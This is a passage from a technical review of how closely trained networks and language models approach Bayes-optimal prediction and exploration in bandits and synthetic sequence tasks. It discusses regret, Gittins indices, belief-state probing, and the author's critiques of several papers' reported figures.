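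Adding up action-value gaps also gives a much less noisy estimate of regret than playing the game and comparing returns. In the two-pull bandit, the Bayes-optimal policy's return has a standard deviation of 0.65, so it would take about 24,000 games for its advantage of 0.0083 over always choosing B to reach two standard errors. The gaps don't depend on how the coin lands, just as a KL divergence doesn't depend on which symbol comes next. But they require the exact value of every action, which is available only for tasks small enough to solve.

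Meng and colleagues show that if an agent chooses by estimating $\Delta$, its excess regret never exceeds the average size of its errors, because an error can only reverse a choice if it is at least as large as the gap. But large errors don't always cause regret. An agent that estimates A's success rate after one head as 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.67, will still pull A and incur no excess regret.

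### Calculating the Bayes-optimal return

For small tasks, one can find the Bayes-optimal policy by working backwards. On the last pull, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward, whatever the belief state. On the pull before it, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the value of the belief state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. With $k$ pulls left, the value of belief state $b$ is

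$$V_k(b)=\max_a\sum_y P(y\,|\,b,a)\,\big[r(y)+V_{k-1}(b_{a,y})\big],$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $b_{a,y}$ is the belief state after updating on it. This method is *dynamic programming* over beliefs.

If the game never ends and later rewards count for less, we can start with a rough guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly until they converge. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, do this for a two-armed bandit with two possible hidden states, where a single number describes the belief state. The optimal policy sometimes pulls the arm that looks worse, as it does on the first pull of A. When future rewards count for more, it does so over a wider range of beliefs, because the agent has longer to use what it learns.

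The calculation soon becomes too large as arms and pulls are added. When each pull either wins or loses, the belief state is the count of wins and losses on each arm, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of belief states on the order of $h^{2n}$ for $n$ arms and $h$ pulls. Two arms and up to 40 pulls give 135,751 belief states, which a computer can handle easily. Five arms give about 75 billion with up to 50 pulls and about two billion billion with up to 300.

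For some bandits, the *Gittins index* avoids this explosion. Suppose an agent can pull an unknown arm for as long as it likes and then switch permanently to a safe arm. The unknown arm's index is the safe payment that would make the agent indifferent between trying that arm and switching at once. One can compute the index for each arm separately, and the optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index. A uniform-prior coin has an expected reward of 0.5, but its index is 0.76 if each reward counts for 5% less than the one before. The difference reflects the value of finding out that the coin is a good one. *The Gittins Index* (2025) covers uses well beyond bandits, including scheduling and finding the best settings for a system. In many of these harder problems, the index policy performs well but isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

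The guarantee for bandits requires an infinite series of discounted rewards, with independent arms that change only when the agent pulls them. For short episodes, the index is only an approximation. With two pulls and no discounting, the break-even payment $\lambda$ for the coin satisfies

$$0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\lambda=2\lambda,$$

which gives $\lambda=5/9$, or about 0.556. This is why the coin is only just worth trying when arm B pays 0.55. An agent that used the infinite-game index of 0.76 would also try the coin when B paid 0.70, and would lose at least 0.2 by doing so.

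### Agents with a Bayes-optimal reference

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used Gittins indices as the reference for a two-armed bandit with 40-pull episodes and a discount factor of 0.95. The indices assume an infinite game, in which pulls after the fortieth would carry 13% of the total weight. The reference policy therefore explores slightly too much near the end of the episode. Its return may fall short of the true optimum, so a network could in principle beat it. The effect is probably small, but dynamic programming over the 135,751 possible records of wins and losses on the two arms would have removed it.

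Kuo and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, which carry a memory from one step to the next. One learned from reward alone, like the networks of Mikulik and colleagues. The other also had a module that learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the reference return in the two-armed bandit and in bandits whose payouts changed over time. For the changing bandits, Kuo and colleagues calculated the reference by dynamic programming on a grid of beliefs.

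The networks learned different policies in an "oracle bandit" with eleven arms and six pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that pays 5. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls the eleventh arm once and then the valuable arm five times, for an undiscounted average of 25.55. An agent that knew the valuable arm from the start would earn 30, so even the Bayes-optimal policy has a regret of 4.45. An agent that ignored the eleventh arm and tried the others one by one would average only 14.4. The network with the predictive module learned the optimal policy. The conventional network learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained.

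Wu and colleagues also compared their transformers with an exact Bayes-optimal policy and with a *one-step planner*, which updates its beliefs correctly but values each clue as if it were the last one it could buy. Over 256 sample tasks, the Bayes-optimal policy averaged 0.770 and the one-step planner 0.716. They then collected histories in which the two clearly preferred different actions. The transformer trained on final rewards matched the Bayes-optimal policy 88.7% of the time and the one-step planner 8.1% of the time. Another transformer, which was rewarded at each step for immediate progress, matched the Bayes-optimal policy 11.4% of the time and the one-step planner 86.5% of the time.

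Wu and colleagues warn against comparing regrets across objectives. The transformer trained on step-by-step rewards had a reported regret of 0.007, and the one trained on final rewards had 0.010, but the 0.007 is a shortfall from the best policy for the step-by-step rewards. When both networks played full episodes with up to six clues, a length they had not seen in training, their shortfalls in final reward were 0.052 and 0.019 respectively. A simple readout could recover the correct belief state from either network's internal activity with similar accuracy. The step-by-step network's extra regret therefore seems to come from how it used its information, which could not have been determined from regret alone.

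*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of language models and people with an exact optimum. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable on each round, then names the biased one. Only this final answer counts. Dynamic programming gives an optimal success rate of 67.8%, averaged over the game lengths. A player who already knew the biased button would score 100%, so about 32 percentage points of regret are unavoidable. The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded in about 61% of games, so their regret was about 7 points higher than the optimal policy's. The best language models, including GPT-5 mini from 2025, did about as well as the people.

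Guiomar and colleagues split this excess again. They asked how often an ideal reasoner would have found the biased button from the evidence each player collected. The ideal reasoner's shortfall from 67.8% is the loss from poor evidence, and any further shortfall by the player is the loss from wrong conclusions. Letting eight models reason longer before each choice cut the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 points, but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. Several models then drew conclusions at least as well as people did. Every model still lost more than people did from poor evidence, although in one condition the difference could be due to chance.

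Without extended reasoning, for example, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, its final answer had on average a 52% chance of being right, given the evidence it had gathered. Extended reasoning raised that chance to 80%. A single regret figure would have shown that the model improved, but not at which of its two tasks.

### Agents compared only with the best arm

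More often, researchers measure regret against an agent that always pulls the best arm. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tries to make language models explore better without further training, defines regret this way. Even with this reference, a long run can show that an agent has stopped learning. Unavoidable regret usually grows more and more slowly as evidence accumulates, so an agent whose total regret keeps rising at a constant rate is repeating avoidable mistakes.

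Arumugam and Griffiths used this test on language models that carried out Thompson sampling, with separate prompts for updating a written belief, drawing a hypothesis from it and acting on that hypothesis. In an environment with random transitions, GPT-4o's total regret grew linearly, while o1-mini's was about the same as that of a conventional implementation of Thompson sampling. This is good evidence that o1-mini, the stronger model, learned the task. But regret was measured against a policy with full knowledge of the environment, and the comparison was with Thompson sampling, so we can't tell how far either model was from Bayes-optimal.

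Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, compared a meta-trained transformer with Thompson sampling. They fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 to choose among three arms whose success rates stayed fixed for 30 rounds on average. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and full knowledge scores 1, the transformer scored 0.704 and Thompson sampling 0.614. A version of the transformer with a shorter memory scored 0.792.

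They did not compute a Bayes-optimal score, so it is hard to judge how good 0.704 is. In the two-pull bandit, the Bayes-optimal policy scores only 0.23 on the same scale. A longer game leaves more time to use what one learns, so the Bayes-optimal score is higher, but still below 1. Computing it looks feasible here. If the success rates change with probability 1/30 after each round, later rewards carry the same weight as under a discount factor of 29/30. Gittins indices would then apply directly, provided that the agent can tell when the rates have changed.

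Rentschler and Roberts also trained a transformer to maximise only the immediate reward, and it did about as well in the bandit. An agent can therefore beat Thompson sampling in their bandit without having learned to give up immediate reward for information that increases later reward. They suggest that the transformer's uncertainty makes its choices vary at first, much as Thompson sampling does, so it explores without planning to. In a maze-like task, a similar change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

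Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025 on two bandit tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In the first, each game lasts ten rounds and has two arms, whose fixed average payouts are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. People and models both had low regret against the best arm, slightly lower than Thompson sampling's. The differences between them were about as large as the regret from one pull of the worse arm, which averages 11.3 points. Even a Bayes-optimal agent loses an average of 5.6 points on the first pull, because it has no information yet about which arm is better. Zhang and colleagues did not compute the rest of the unavoidable regret. Dynamic programming on a grid would have approximated it well, since the belief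 state consists of only a count and an average for each arm.

In the second bandit, the payouts of four arms drift over 300 rounds. People had the lowest regret, and models that reasoned before choosing came closer to them than models that did not. Zhang and colleagues measured regret against the highest reward that any arm would have given in each round, including that round's random noise, so even an agent that knew every arm's current average would have some regret. People and models can be compared fairly because both face the same reference, but the size of the regret is a poor measure of distance from the Bayes-optimal policy.

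### Does training make language models too greedy?

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 language models to play bandits and argue that the lower regret came with a drawback. The training games had five arms and 50 rounds, and the models were tested on 64 games of 300 rounds. Some models learned from rewards, while others learned to imitate *UCB* (upper confidence bound). UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with a larger bonus for arms it has seldom tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. The table gives results for the larger model on games with normally distributed rewards. A *suffix failure* is a game in which the agent never returns to the best arm after a given round, here round 150.

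| Policy | Reward per round, first 50 | Reward per round, all 300 | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Trained on examples of UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Trained with rewards for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Always the best average so far | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0% |

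The model rewarded for matching UCB earned slightly more than UCB itself but abandoned the best arm twice as often. Its written reasoning suggests why. UCB's bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\log t/N}$, where $t$ is the round and $N$ is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm. This bonus grows while the agent neglects an arm, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. The model nearly always wrote $\log(N+1)$ in place of $\log t$, which keeps a neglected arm's bonus constant, so it may never retry an arm that gave low rewards early on by chance.

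Chen and colleagues make a good case that average regret can hide such a change in strategy. The evidence that the change is a serious flaw is weaker, since 9.4% and 4.7% of 64 test games are only six games and three. The untrained model had no suffix failures, but it picked the best arm less often than any of the trained models because it kept spreading its choices over all five arms.

A Bayes-optimal agent has suffix failures too. In the two-pull bandit, it gives up on arm A after a tail, even though A is the better arm in about 20% of the games where this happens. It therefore abandons the best arm in about 10% of all games, and any policy that avoided this would earn less. Some greed is right when few rounds remain, and Chen and colleagues trained their models on games of only 50 rounds. To show that the models were too greedy for those games, we would need to know how often the Bayes-optimal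 policy abandons the best arm in them. Chen and colleagues compared the models with UCB, Thompson sampling and greedy rules, but these comparisons don't provide that rate.

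## How close do small networks trained on a known task family come?

When researchers can solve a task family exactly and train a small network only on that family, the network often comes very close to the Bayes-optimal agent. In the earliest of the experiments below, networks forecast 20 flips of a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, and their total gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor was about 0.006 nats. This means the optimal predictor typically gave the whole sequence only about 0.6% more probability than the network did. Later experiments found similarly small gaps on harder tasks, but in some exactly solvable families the same kind of network completely missed part of the structure.

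### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues chose ten prediction tasks and four bandits for which they could calculate the ideal agent's behaviour. Three of the prediction tasks used coins with different priors, and three used three-sided dice. In the other four, each observation was drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown mean or an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. The bandits had two arms, which gave rewards that were either 0 or 1, or normally distributed. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the ideal agent needs to remember at most four numbers in each task.

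The networks were *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks designed to keep information over many steps. The researchers trained ten on each task from different random starting weights and tested each on 500 episodes. For predictions, the score was the KL divergence from the ideal forecast to the network's, summed over the 20 steps. The median score ranged from 0.001 nats, for coins that mostly land tails, to 0.066 nats, for one of the exponential tasks. Before training, the scores ranged from 3.2 to 241 nats.

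The networks' gap of 0.006 nats on the uniform-prior coin is much smaller than the gaps of two other predictors. One that always answers ½ has a total gap of 2.72 nats over 20 flips. One that updates correctly but starts from the Beta(½, ½) prior has a gap of 0.104 nats, about 17 times the networks' gap. The networks had therefore learned the prior as well as a sensible way of averaging past flips.

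For bandits, the score was the absolute difference between the network's reward and the ideal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues' formula adds up the rewards over 20 pulls, but their figures only make sense as averages per pull. In one bandit, each arm's average payout comes from a standard normal distribution, and an untrained network scored 0.415. Random choice averages 0 points per episode in this bandit, while trying each arm once and then sticking with the one that paid more averages about 7, so the ideal agent's advantage over a whole episode must be far larger than 0.415. On that reading, the trained networks scored between 0.002 and 0.010 per pull, which is 2% to 5% of the untrained networks' scores.

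The bandit reference has the same flaw as the one Kuo and colleagues used, because it also applies Gittins indices to short episodes. With 20 pulls and the same discount factor of 0.95, pulls after the end of the episode would carry 36% of the total weight. A network could therefore earn more than the reference agent, and the score wouldn't show which was ahead because it is an absolute difference. The error in the reference is probably small, but it could still matter because the differences being measured are also small.

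Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks during training. Runs differed at first, then converged on the Bayes-optimal behaviour along similar paths. The networks learned some parts of the episode before others. Network size mainly affected how fast they learned. Layers of three units would be enough in principle for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks learned slowly and erratically. The main experiments therefore used 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits.

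To see what happens when a network can't represent the ideal agent, the researchers trained feedforward networks, which have no memory, on a window of the most recent observations. Short windows led to much worse scores. With a window as long as the episode, these networks almost matched the LSTMs on some tasks, including the dice, but on others their scores levelled off. A full-length window contains every observation, so the remaining shortfall arose because these networks did not learn to combine the observations as well as the LSTMs did.

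### Do the networks' internal states match the ideal agent's?

Good scores on these tasks show that the networks behave like the ideal agent. To find out whether they also compute like it, Mikulik and colleagues tested whether each agent could simulate the other. The ideal agent's state for a coin is a pair of counts, while the LSTM's state is 64 numbers, or 512 in the bandits. The test has four steps:

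1. Give both agents the same observations and record their states.
2. Compress the LSTM's state to as many numbers as the ideal agent's state has, keeping the directions in which it varies most. After training, these directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation.
3. Train a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and measure the *state error* on new episodes. This is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the real ones, on a scale where always guessing the average state would score about 1.
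4. Put the translated state into the second agent and measure the *output error*, which is how far its forecasts or rewards differ from those of the first agent.

The table gives median scores over the ten training runs. The first two numeric columns compare behaviour, and the last two give output errors for the trained networks. Prediction scores are in nats per episode, and bandit scores in reward per pull.

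| Task and prior | Untrained network | Trained network | Ideal agent simulates network | Network simulates ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1, 1) | 3.18 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin, Beta(½, ½) | 5.07 | 0.007 | 0.0008 | 0.088 |
| Coin, Beta(1, 5) | 6.08 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
| Die, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 3.76 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Die, Dirichlet(½, ½, ½) | 6.87 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
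| Die, Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1) | 9.20 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Normal, noise variance 1 | 9.85 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
| Normal, noise variance 0.2 | 25.3 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.746 |
| Exponential, Gamma(1, 0.5) | 155 | 0.066 | 0.842 | 0.412 |
| Exponential, Gamma(5, 1) | 241 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.601 |
| Bandit, both arms Beta(1, 1) | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Bandit, Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
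| Bandit, normal, prior variance 1 | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.430 |
| Bandit, normal, prior variance 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.068 |

The ideal agent simulated the networks well, except on one exponential task. But this direction of the test is the easier one, and an agent that looked up every forecast in a table would also pass. Passing shows that the network behaves well and that its state still contains the ideal agent's statistics, but not that the network has reduced the history to those statistics.

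The networks were much worse at simulating the ideal agent. In three of the four bandits, a trained network running on translated states lost roughly as much reward as an untrained network. Mikulik and colleagues say this is probably because the LSTMs distinguish histories that the ideal agent merges, so no translation of a merged state can be right for all of them. Training does not reward a network for merging such histories.

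Their method may exaggerate the failure. A translated state specifies only the few directions kept in step 2, and the researchers set all the others to their average values. In the normal task with noise variance 0.2, this translation was almost perfect for the directions it covered, with a state error of only 0.006. The output error was still 0.746 nats, so the network's forecasts seem to depend on details of its state that the test replaced with averages.

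In the bandits, the ideal agent's statistics were often about as easy to read from an untrained control network as from a trained one. With Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) arms, for example, the state error was 0.028 before training and 0.040 afterwards. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so its state records the whole history in a scrambled form. A translator can learn to extract the counts from that state, even though the untrained network doesn't use them. Decoding a belief state from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to compute one, unless the same method fails on an untrained network.

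### Later work on changing sources and computer programs

The same DeepMind group then tried richer task families. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on data sources whose hidden parameters jump at unannounced moments, so the ideal predictor has to infer both when each jump happened and what the current parameters are. Both recurrent networks and transformers learned to approximate the known Bayes-optimal algorithms closely. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated computer programs. No computer can exactly calculate Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor for all computable sequences, so nobody can measure a network's exact gap from it.

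### Transformers on four harder tasks

Agarwal and colleagues went back to tasks with exact solutions, but chose task families too large for a network to memorise. They call these tests "Bayesian wind tunnels" because each one studies a small model under controlled conditions, as engineers do with model aircraft. They trained a new network for each of the four tasks. The transformers had between about 0.6 million and 2.7 million parameters.

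One task is to match 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs, which can be done in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways. The transformer's uncertainty, measured by entropy, differed from the ideal predictor's by an average of 0.003 bits.

The second task uses *hidden Markov models*. The system moves at random among five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Every sequence has new probabilities, but a header at the start lists them, so the network has to infer only the current state. Write $T(s\,|\,s')$ for the probability of moving from state $s'$ to $s$, and $E(o\,|\,s)$ for the probability that state $s$ emits symbol $o$. The ideal agent's belief after the symbol $o_t$ is

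$$\alpha_t(s)\ \propto\ E(o_t\,|\,s)\sum_{s'}T(s\,|\,s')\,\alpha_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum adjusts the old belief for a possible change of state, and the factor in front updates the adjusted belief on the new symbol. On sequences of 20 symbols, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits.

The third task is regression. The network sees six examples of a noisy linear relationship with three unknown weights, then forecasts a seventh output. Its forecasts diverged from the ideal by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for a feedforward network of similar size. That is good, but it is about 40 times the 0.00082 nats reported for matching, so Agarwal and colleagues seem wrong to describe all these results as "exact" inference.

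In the last task, recall, the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and must name the partner of a given symbol. The pairs determine the right answer, so the task tests memory rather than how well the network handles uncertainty. The transformer got every answer right.

### How reliable are the hidden Markov scores?

Agarwal and colleagues report a divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation of 0.018 for the hidden Markov task. These figures can't describe the same forecasts, because a total variation that large would violate Pinsker's inequality, whether or not its definition includes the factor of one half. The paper doesn't give a formula for either measure.

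On the matching task, the divergence was 0.00082 nats and the total variation was 0.027. These figures are also incompatible under the usual definition of total variation, which allows at most 0.020 at that divergence. They are compatible if the definition omits the factor of one half, which raises the limit to 0.040. An unusual definition could therefore explain the matching scores but not the hidden Markov ones.

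The hidden Markov scores may also refer to different forecasts. Agarwal and colleagues describe the network's output in one place as a forecast of the next symbol and in another as a distribution over the current hidden state. Both figures could be right if they calculated one measure on each. The entropy errors also differ. When they compare architectures, they report an error of 0.049 bits for another transformer with about 2.7 million parameters, which is 650 times the first transformer's error of 0.000075 bits. They attribute the gap to the first network being optimised for the task and the second being smaller, but the two have almost the same number of parameters.

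There is still good evidence that transformers learned to track the hidden state, because a feedforward network's entropy error was about 0.4 bits, eight times that of the weaker transformer. But the 0.00011-nat figure should not be used as a measured gap to Bayes-optimal performance until someone recalculates it.

### Which architectures succeed, and for how long?

The architecture comparison included *Mamba*, a newer design that carries forward a fixed-size memory with an update rule that depends on the current input. The first two columns of numbers give the average entropy error in bits.

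| Architecture | Matching | Hidden Markov | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | no better than chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with three abilities that Bayesian inference can require: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward while the hidden thing changes, and looking up a stored item by its content. They conclude that transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, and LSTMs have only the first. They add that this describes what the networks learned under standard training, and that other methods might narrow the differences.

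The conclusion about LSTMs still looks too general. The recurrent networks of Genewein and colleagues did well on sources that change, and those of Kuo and colleagues came close to the optimum in bandits with changing payouts. In those experiments, the rules of change were the same for the whole family, so training could store them in the network's weights. In the hidden Markov task, each sequence has its own rules, which the network must read from the header and apply at every step. The LSTM may have failed because of this extra requirement.

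Agarwal and colleagues also tested the more accurate hidden Markov transformer on sequences longer than the 20 steps used in training. Its entropy error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 bits at 50. They regard the smooth increase as strong evidence that the network learned a general procedure for updating. The errors are small, but the error at 50 steps is nearly 400 times the error at 20. Because the exact procedure works equally well at any length, the network must have learned an approximation that suits the lengths it was trained on.

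A near-perfect score at the training length doesn't guarantee that a network will do well on longer sequences. The researchers modified a transformer by removing attention from its top two layers. Its error at 20 steps was only 0.0016 bits, which would normally count as excellent, but it rose to 0.555 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the maximum entropy for five symbols is 2.32 bits. Two networks that both looked almost perfect on the training family had learned procedures that generalised very differently.

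The networks' internal activity is consistent with their scores. In Mamba's last layer, the activity formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. A linear readout from that layer explained 40% of the variation in the ideal agent's uncertainty, compared with only 0.4% in the LSTM. The readout is a less demanding test than simulation because it recovers a single number and does not check whether the network uses it.

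### Choosing between kinds of rule

In all these tasks, the network can learn during training what kind of rule generates the data. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made the kind of rule uncertain as well. In their first task, each sequence is equally likely to come from either of two classes of rule on the numbers 0 to 15. A *rotation* adds the same amount to every number, wrapping round after 15. The other class consists of arbitrary one-to-one matchings, of which there are about 21 trillion.

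Suppose the first two pairs are 3→9 and 7→13. Both fit a rotation by 6. A random rotation would produce these two outputs with probability 1/16, and a random matching with probability 1/(16 × 15). The odds are therefore 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.94. A third pair that fits would raise the odds to 210 to 1. The odds rise this quickly because there are only 16 rotations, far fewer than the number of possible matchings. The ideal predictor forecasts the next output by averaging its predictions under the two classes, weighted by these probabilities.

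A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. The error fell to 0.008 bits at 25 million parameters and 0.005 bits at 152 million. Errors were much larger when the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and supplied a header that gave the order of the symbols. The small network's error was 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits.

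A predictor that rules out used outputs perfectly, but does not account for the possibility that the rule is a rotation, would have an average entropy error of 1.275 bits on equal numbers of rotations and arbitrary matchings. This almost exactly matches the small network's reported error of 1.28 bits, so the network seems to have learned the first part of the ideal computation completely and the second part not at all.

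Dalal and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause of the failure. When the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meanings throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the network doesn't need actual numbers as input. Another network learned to use the header to translate symbols into numbers with 100% accuracy. But when a network had to use the header and then add a given amount, it was right only 18.6% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. The difficulty therefore lies in combining the two steps, at least one of which a network can easily learn separately.

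Transformers still perform well with changing symbols if they can recognise the class without arithmetic. In an *involution*, the numbers form pairs that map to each other, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. Transformers distinguished involutions from arbitrary matchings with errors of 0.011 bits for numbers and 0.009 bits for changing symbols. They also learned to distinguish involutions from rules that cycle numbers in groups of three. Their entropy error on this task was higher, at about 0.077 bits, but the probability they implicitly gave to each class was within 0.001 of the correct value on average.

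The networks failed on more complicated arithmetic even with ordinary numbers. The simplest case was the rule $f(x)=ax+b$, with only the remainder after division by 17 kept. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues suggest that finding $a$ is too hard because it requires a form of division. But finding $c$ in the rule $f(x)=cx$ also requires division, and the networks succeeded on that rule with an error of 0.03 bits.

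The rule $f(x)=cx$ was easier because it is a rotation with the numbers relabelled, and the networks had already handled a fixed relabelling. The powers of 3 modulo 17 run through all the numbers from 1 to 16 in the order 1, 3, 9, 10, 13 and so on, and multiplying by a fixed $c$ moves every number the same distance along this list. A more plausible explanation for the failure on $ax+b$ is that the network has to combine two pairs before it can predict anything, whereas a single pair determines a rotation.

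The training may also have been too short. On rotations with ordinary numbers, one network showed no sign of considering the class of rule for 80,000 steps, then suddenly learned to do so. Starting with mostly rotations made learning about five times faster. Dalal and colleagues did not try this, or longer training, on $ax+b$, and they leave open whether the rule is unlearnable in principle. They report similar failures for quadratic and more complex rules, but those are harder to interpret. No quadratic rule of this kind is one-to-one, so a repeated output should immediately rule out a matching. However, their formulas cover only records without repeated outputs.

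### What the small gaps depend on

All the small gaps in these experiments, and Feder and Urbanke's very small gap on uniform-prior coins, came from favourable conditions. The researchers could calculate the ideal forecast or a close substitute for the ideal policy, they drew the test tasks from the training prior, and they trained small networks on a single family with a practically unlimited supply of new sequences.

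Because the comparison requires tasks with an exact solution, the results may look better than they would on a wider range of tasks. Task families that people can solve exactly often have short sufficient statistics, such as a pair of counts, which a small network can store easily. But the rotation results show that a task can be easy to solve exactly and still be hard to learn.

Scores can also change drastically when the test tasks no longer come from the training family. Dalal and colleagues tested the 25-million-parameter network, which had an error of 0.008 bits on ordinary numbers, on symbols with changing meanings. The rotations and the probabilities of the two classes stayed the same, and the header contained everything needed to translate the symbols. The network's error rose to 1.42 bits, slightly higher than that of a predictor that did not account for rotations.

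## When does a small gap fail to show that an agent updates beliefs?

A small gap is weak evidence of belief updating if a simpler rule (a *rival predictor*) would score almost as well on the same test. Mikulik and colleagues' small gap on the uniform-prior coin was stronger evidence because the rivals did much worse, but on many tests the rivals score much closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

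### Late in a sequence, the prior hardly matters

Suppose the coin's bias comes from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), but an agent assumes Beta(½, ½). After one head, the Bayes-optimal forecast is 2/3 and the agent's is 3/4, a gap of 0.025 bits. After 100 flips with 70 heads, the forecasts are 0.6961 and 0.6980, and the gap is about 0.00001 bits. An agent that just reports the observed frequency, 0.70, has a gap of 0.00005 bits, even though it has no prior and would have been certain of another head after seeing a single one.

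The Beta(½, ½) prior adds half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the record, instead of one of each. Their effect on the forecast shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of real flips. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error, so at a given frequency of heads the gap shrinks roughly as $1/t^2$.

The total cost of the wrong prior is limited too. The flips can't reveal more about which prior produced the bias than the bias itself would, so the agent's extra loss over a whole sequence never exceeds the divergence between the two priors:

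$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{Beta}(1,1)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\big)=\int_0^1\log_2\!\Big(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}\Big)\,d\theta\approx 0.21\text{ bits}.$$

Over 1,000 flips, that is at most 0.0002 bits per flip, so averaging over long sequences gives this agent a nearly perfect score.

The prior doesn't wash out equally fast everywhere. After 100 heads in a row, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives tails a probability of 1/102, about twice as much as the agent does. The gap is 0.0027 bits, some 200 times the gap after 70 heads. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general result of this kind. They bound how far an ideal agent's belief state still is from the true task $\theta^*$ after $T$ observations. The part of the bound that depends on the prior $\pi$ is proportional to

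$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

so the prior's influence fades slowly for tasks that the prior makes improbable. With a normal prior, this term grows with the square of the task's distance from the centre. With a heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme tasks more probability, it grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

Azizian and Hasan then trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from light-tailed and heavy-tailed priors. The networks trained on light-tailed priors did best on test tasks near the centre, and those trained on heavy-tailed priors did best on distant ones. These differences were still visible with up to 64 examples to learn from.

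### When there is little to predict

If the evidence can barely change the best forecast, an agent that ignores it will score well. Suppose every coin in the family has a bias between 0.49 and 0.51. The Bayes-optimal forecast stays in that range too, so an agent can always answer ½, without learning anything, and do at most 0.0003 bits per flip worse on average. The same happens when the outcome is nearly certain. If the bias is uniform between 0.99 and 1, an agent that always forecasts 0.995 also learns nothing, yet it does only 0.0014 bits per flip worse on average than a forecaster who knows the bias, and its gap to Bayes is even smaller.

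*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rival matters. It reports on two-layer transformers trained on grids of cells that change state at random, with probabilities that depend on the states of neighbouring cells. The probabilities are new in every sequence, so the network has to infer them. When cells have two states, each pattern of neighbours acts as a separate coin whose bias has a uniform prior. On these two-state tasks, the networks' average divergence from the Bayes-optimal predictor was between 0.0013 and 0.0044 nats.

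Once a pattern has come up 20 times, an agent that always answers ½ has an average gap of 0.17 nats. The networks did far better, so they clearly use the evidence. But an agent that assumed a Beta(½, ½) prior would have an average gap of 0.0013 nats at that point, about the same as the best of the networks. Kazemian and colleagues scored the networks only after every pattern had appeared at least once, which leaves out the forecasts that depend entirely on the prior. These scores are therefore good evidence that the networks count past outcomes, but weak evidence that they learned the right prior.

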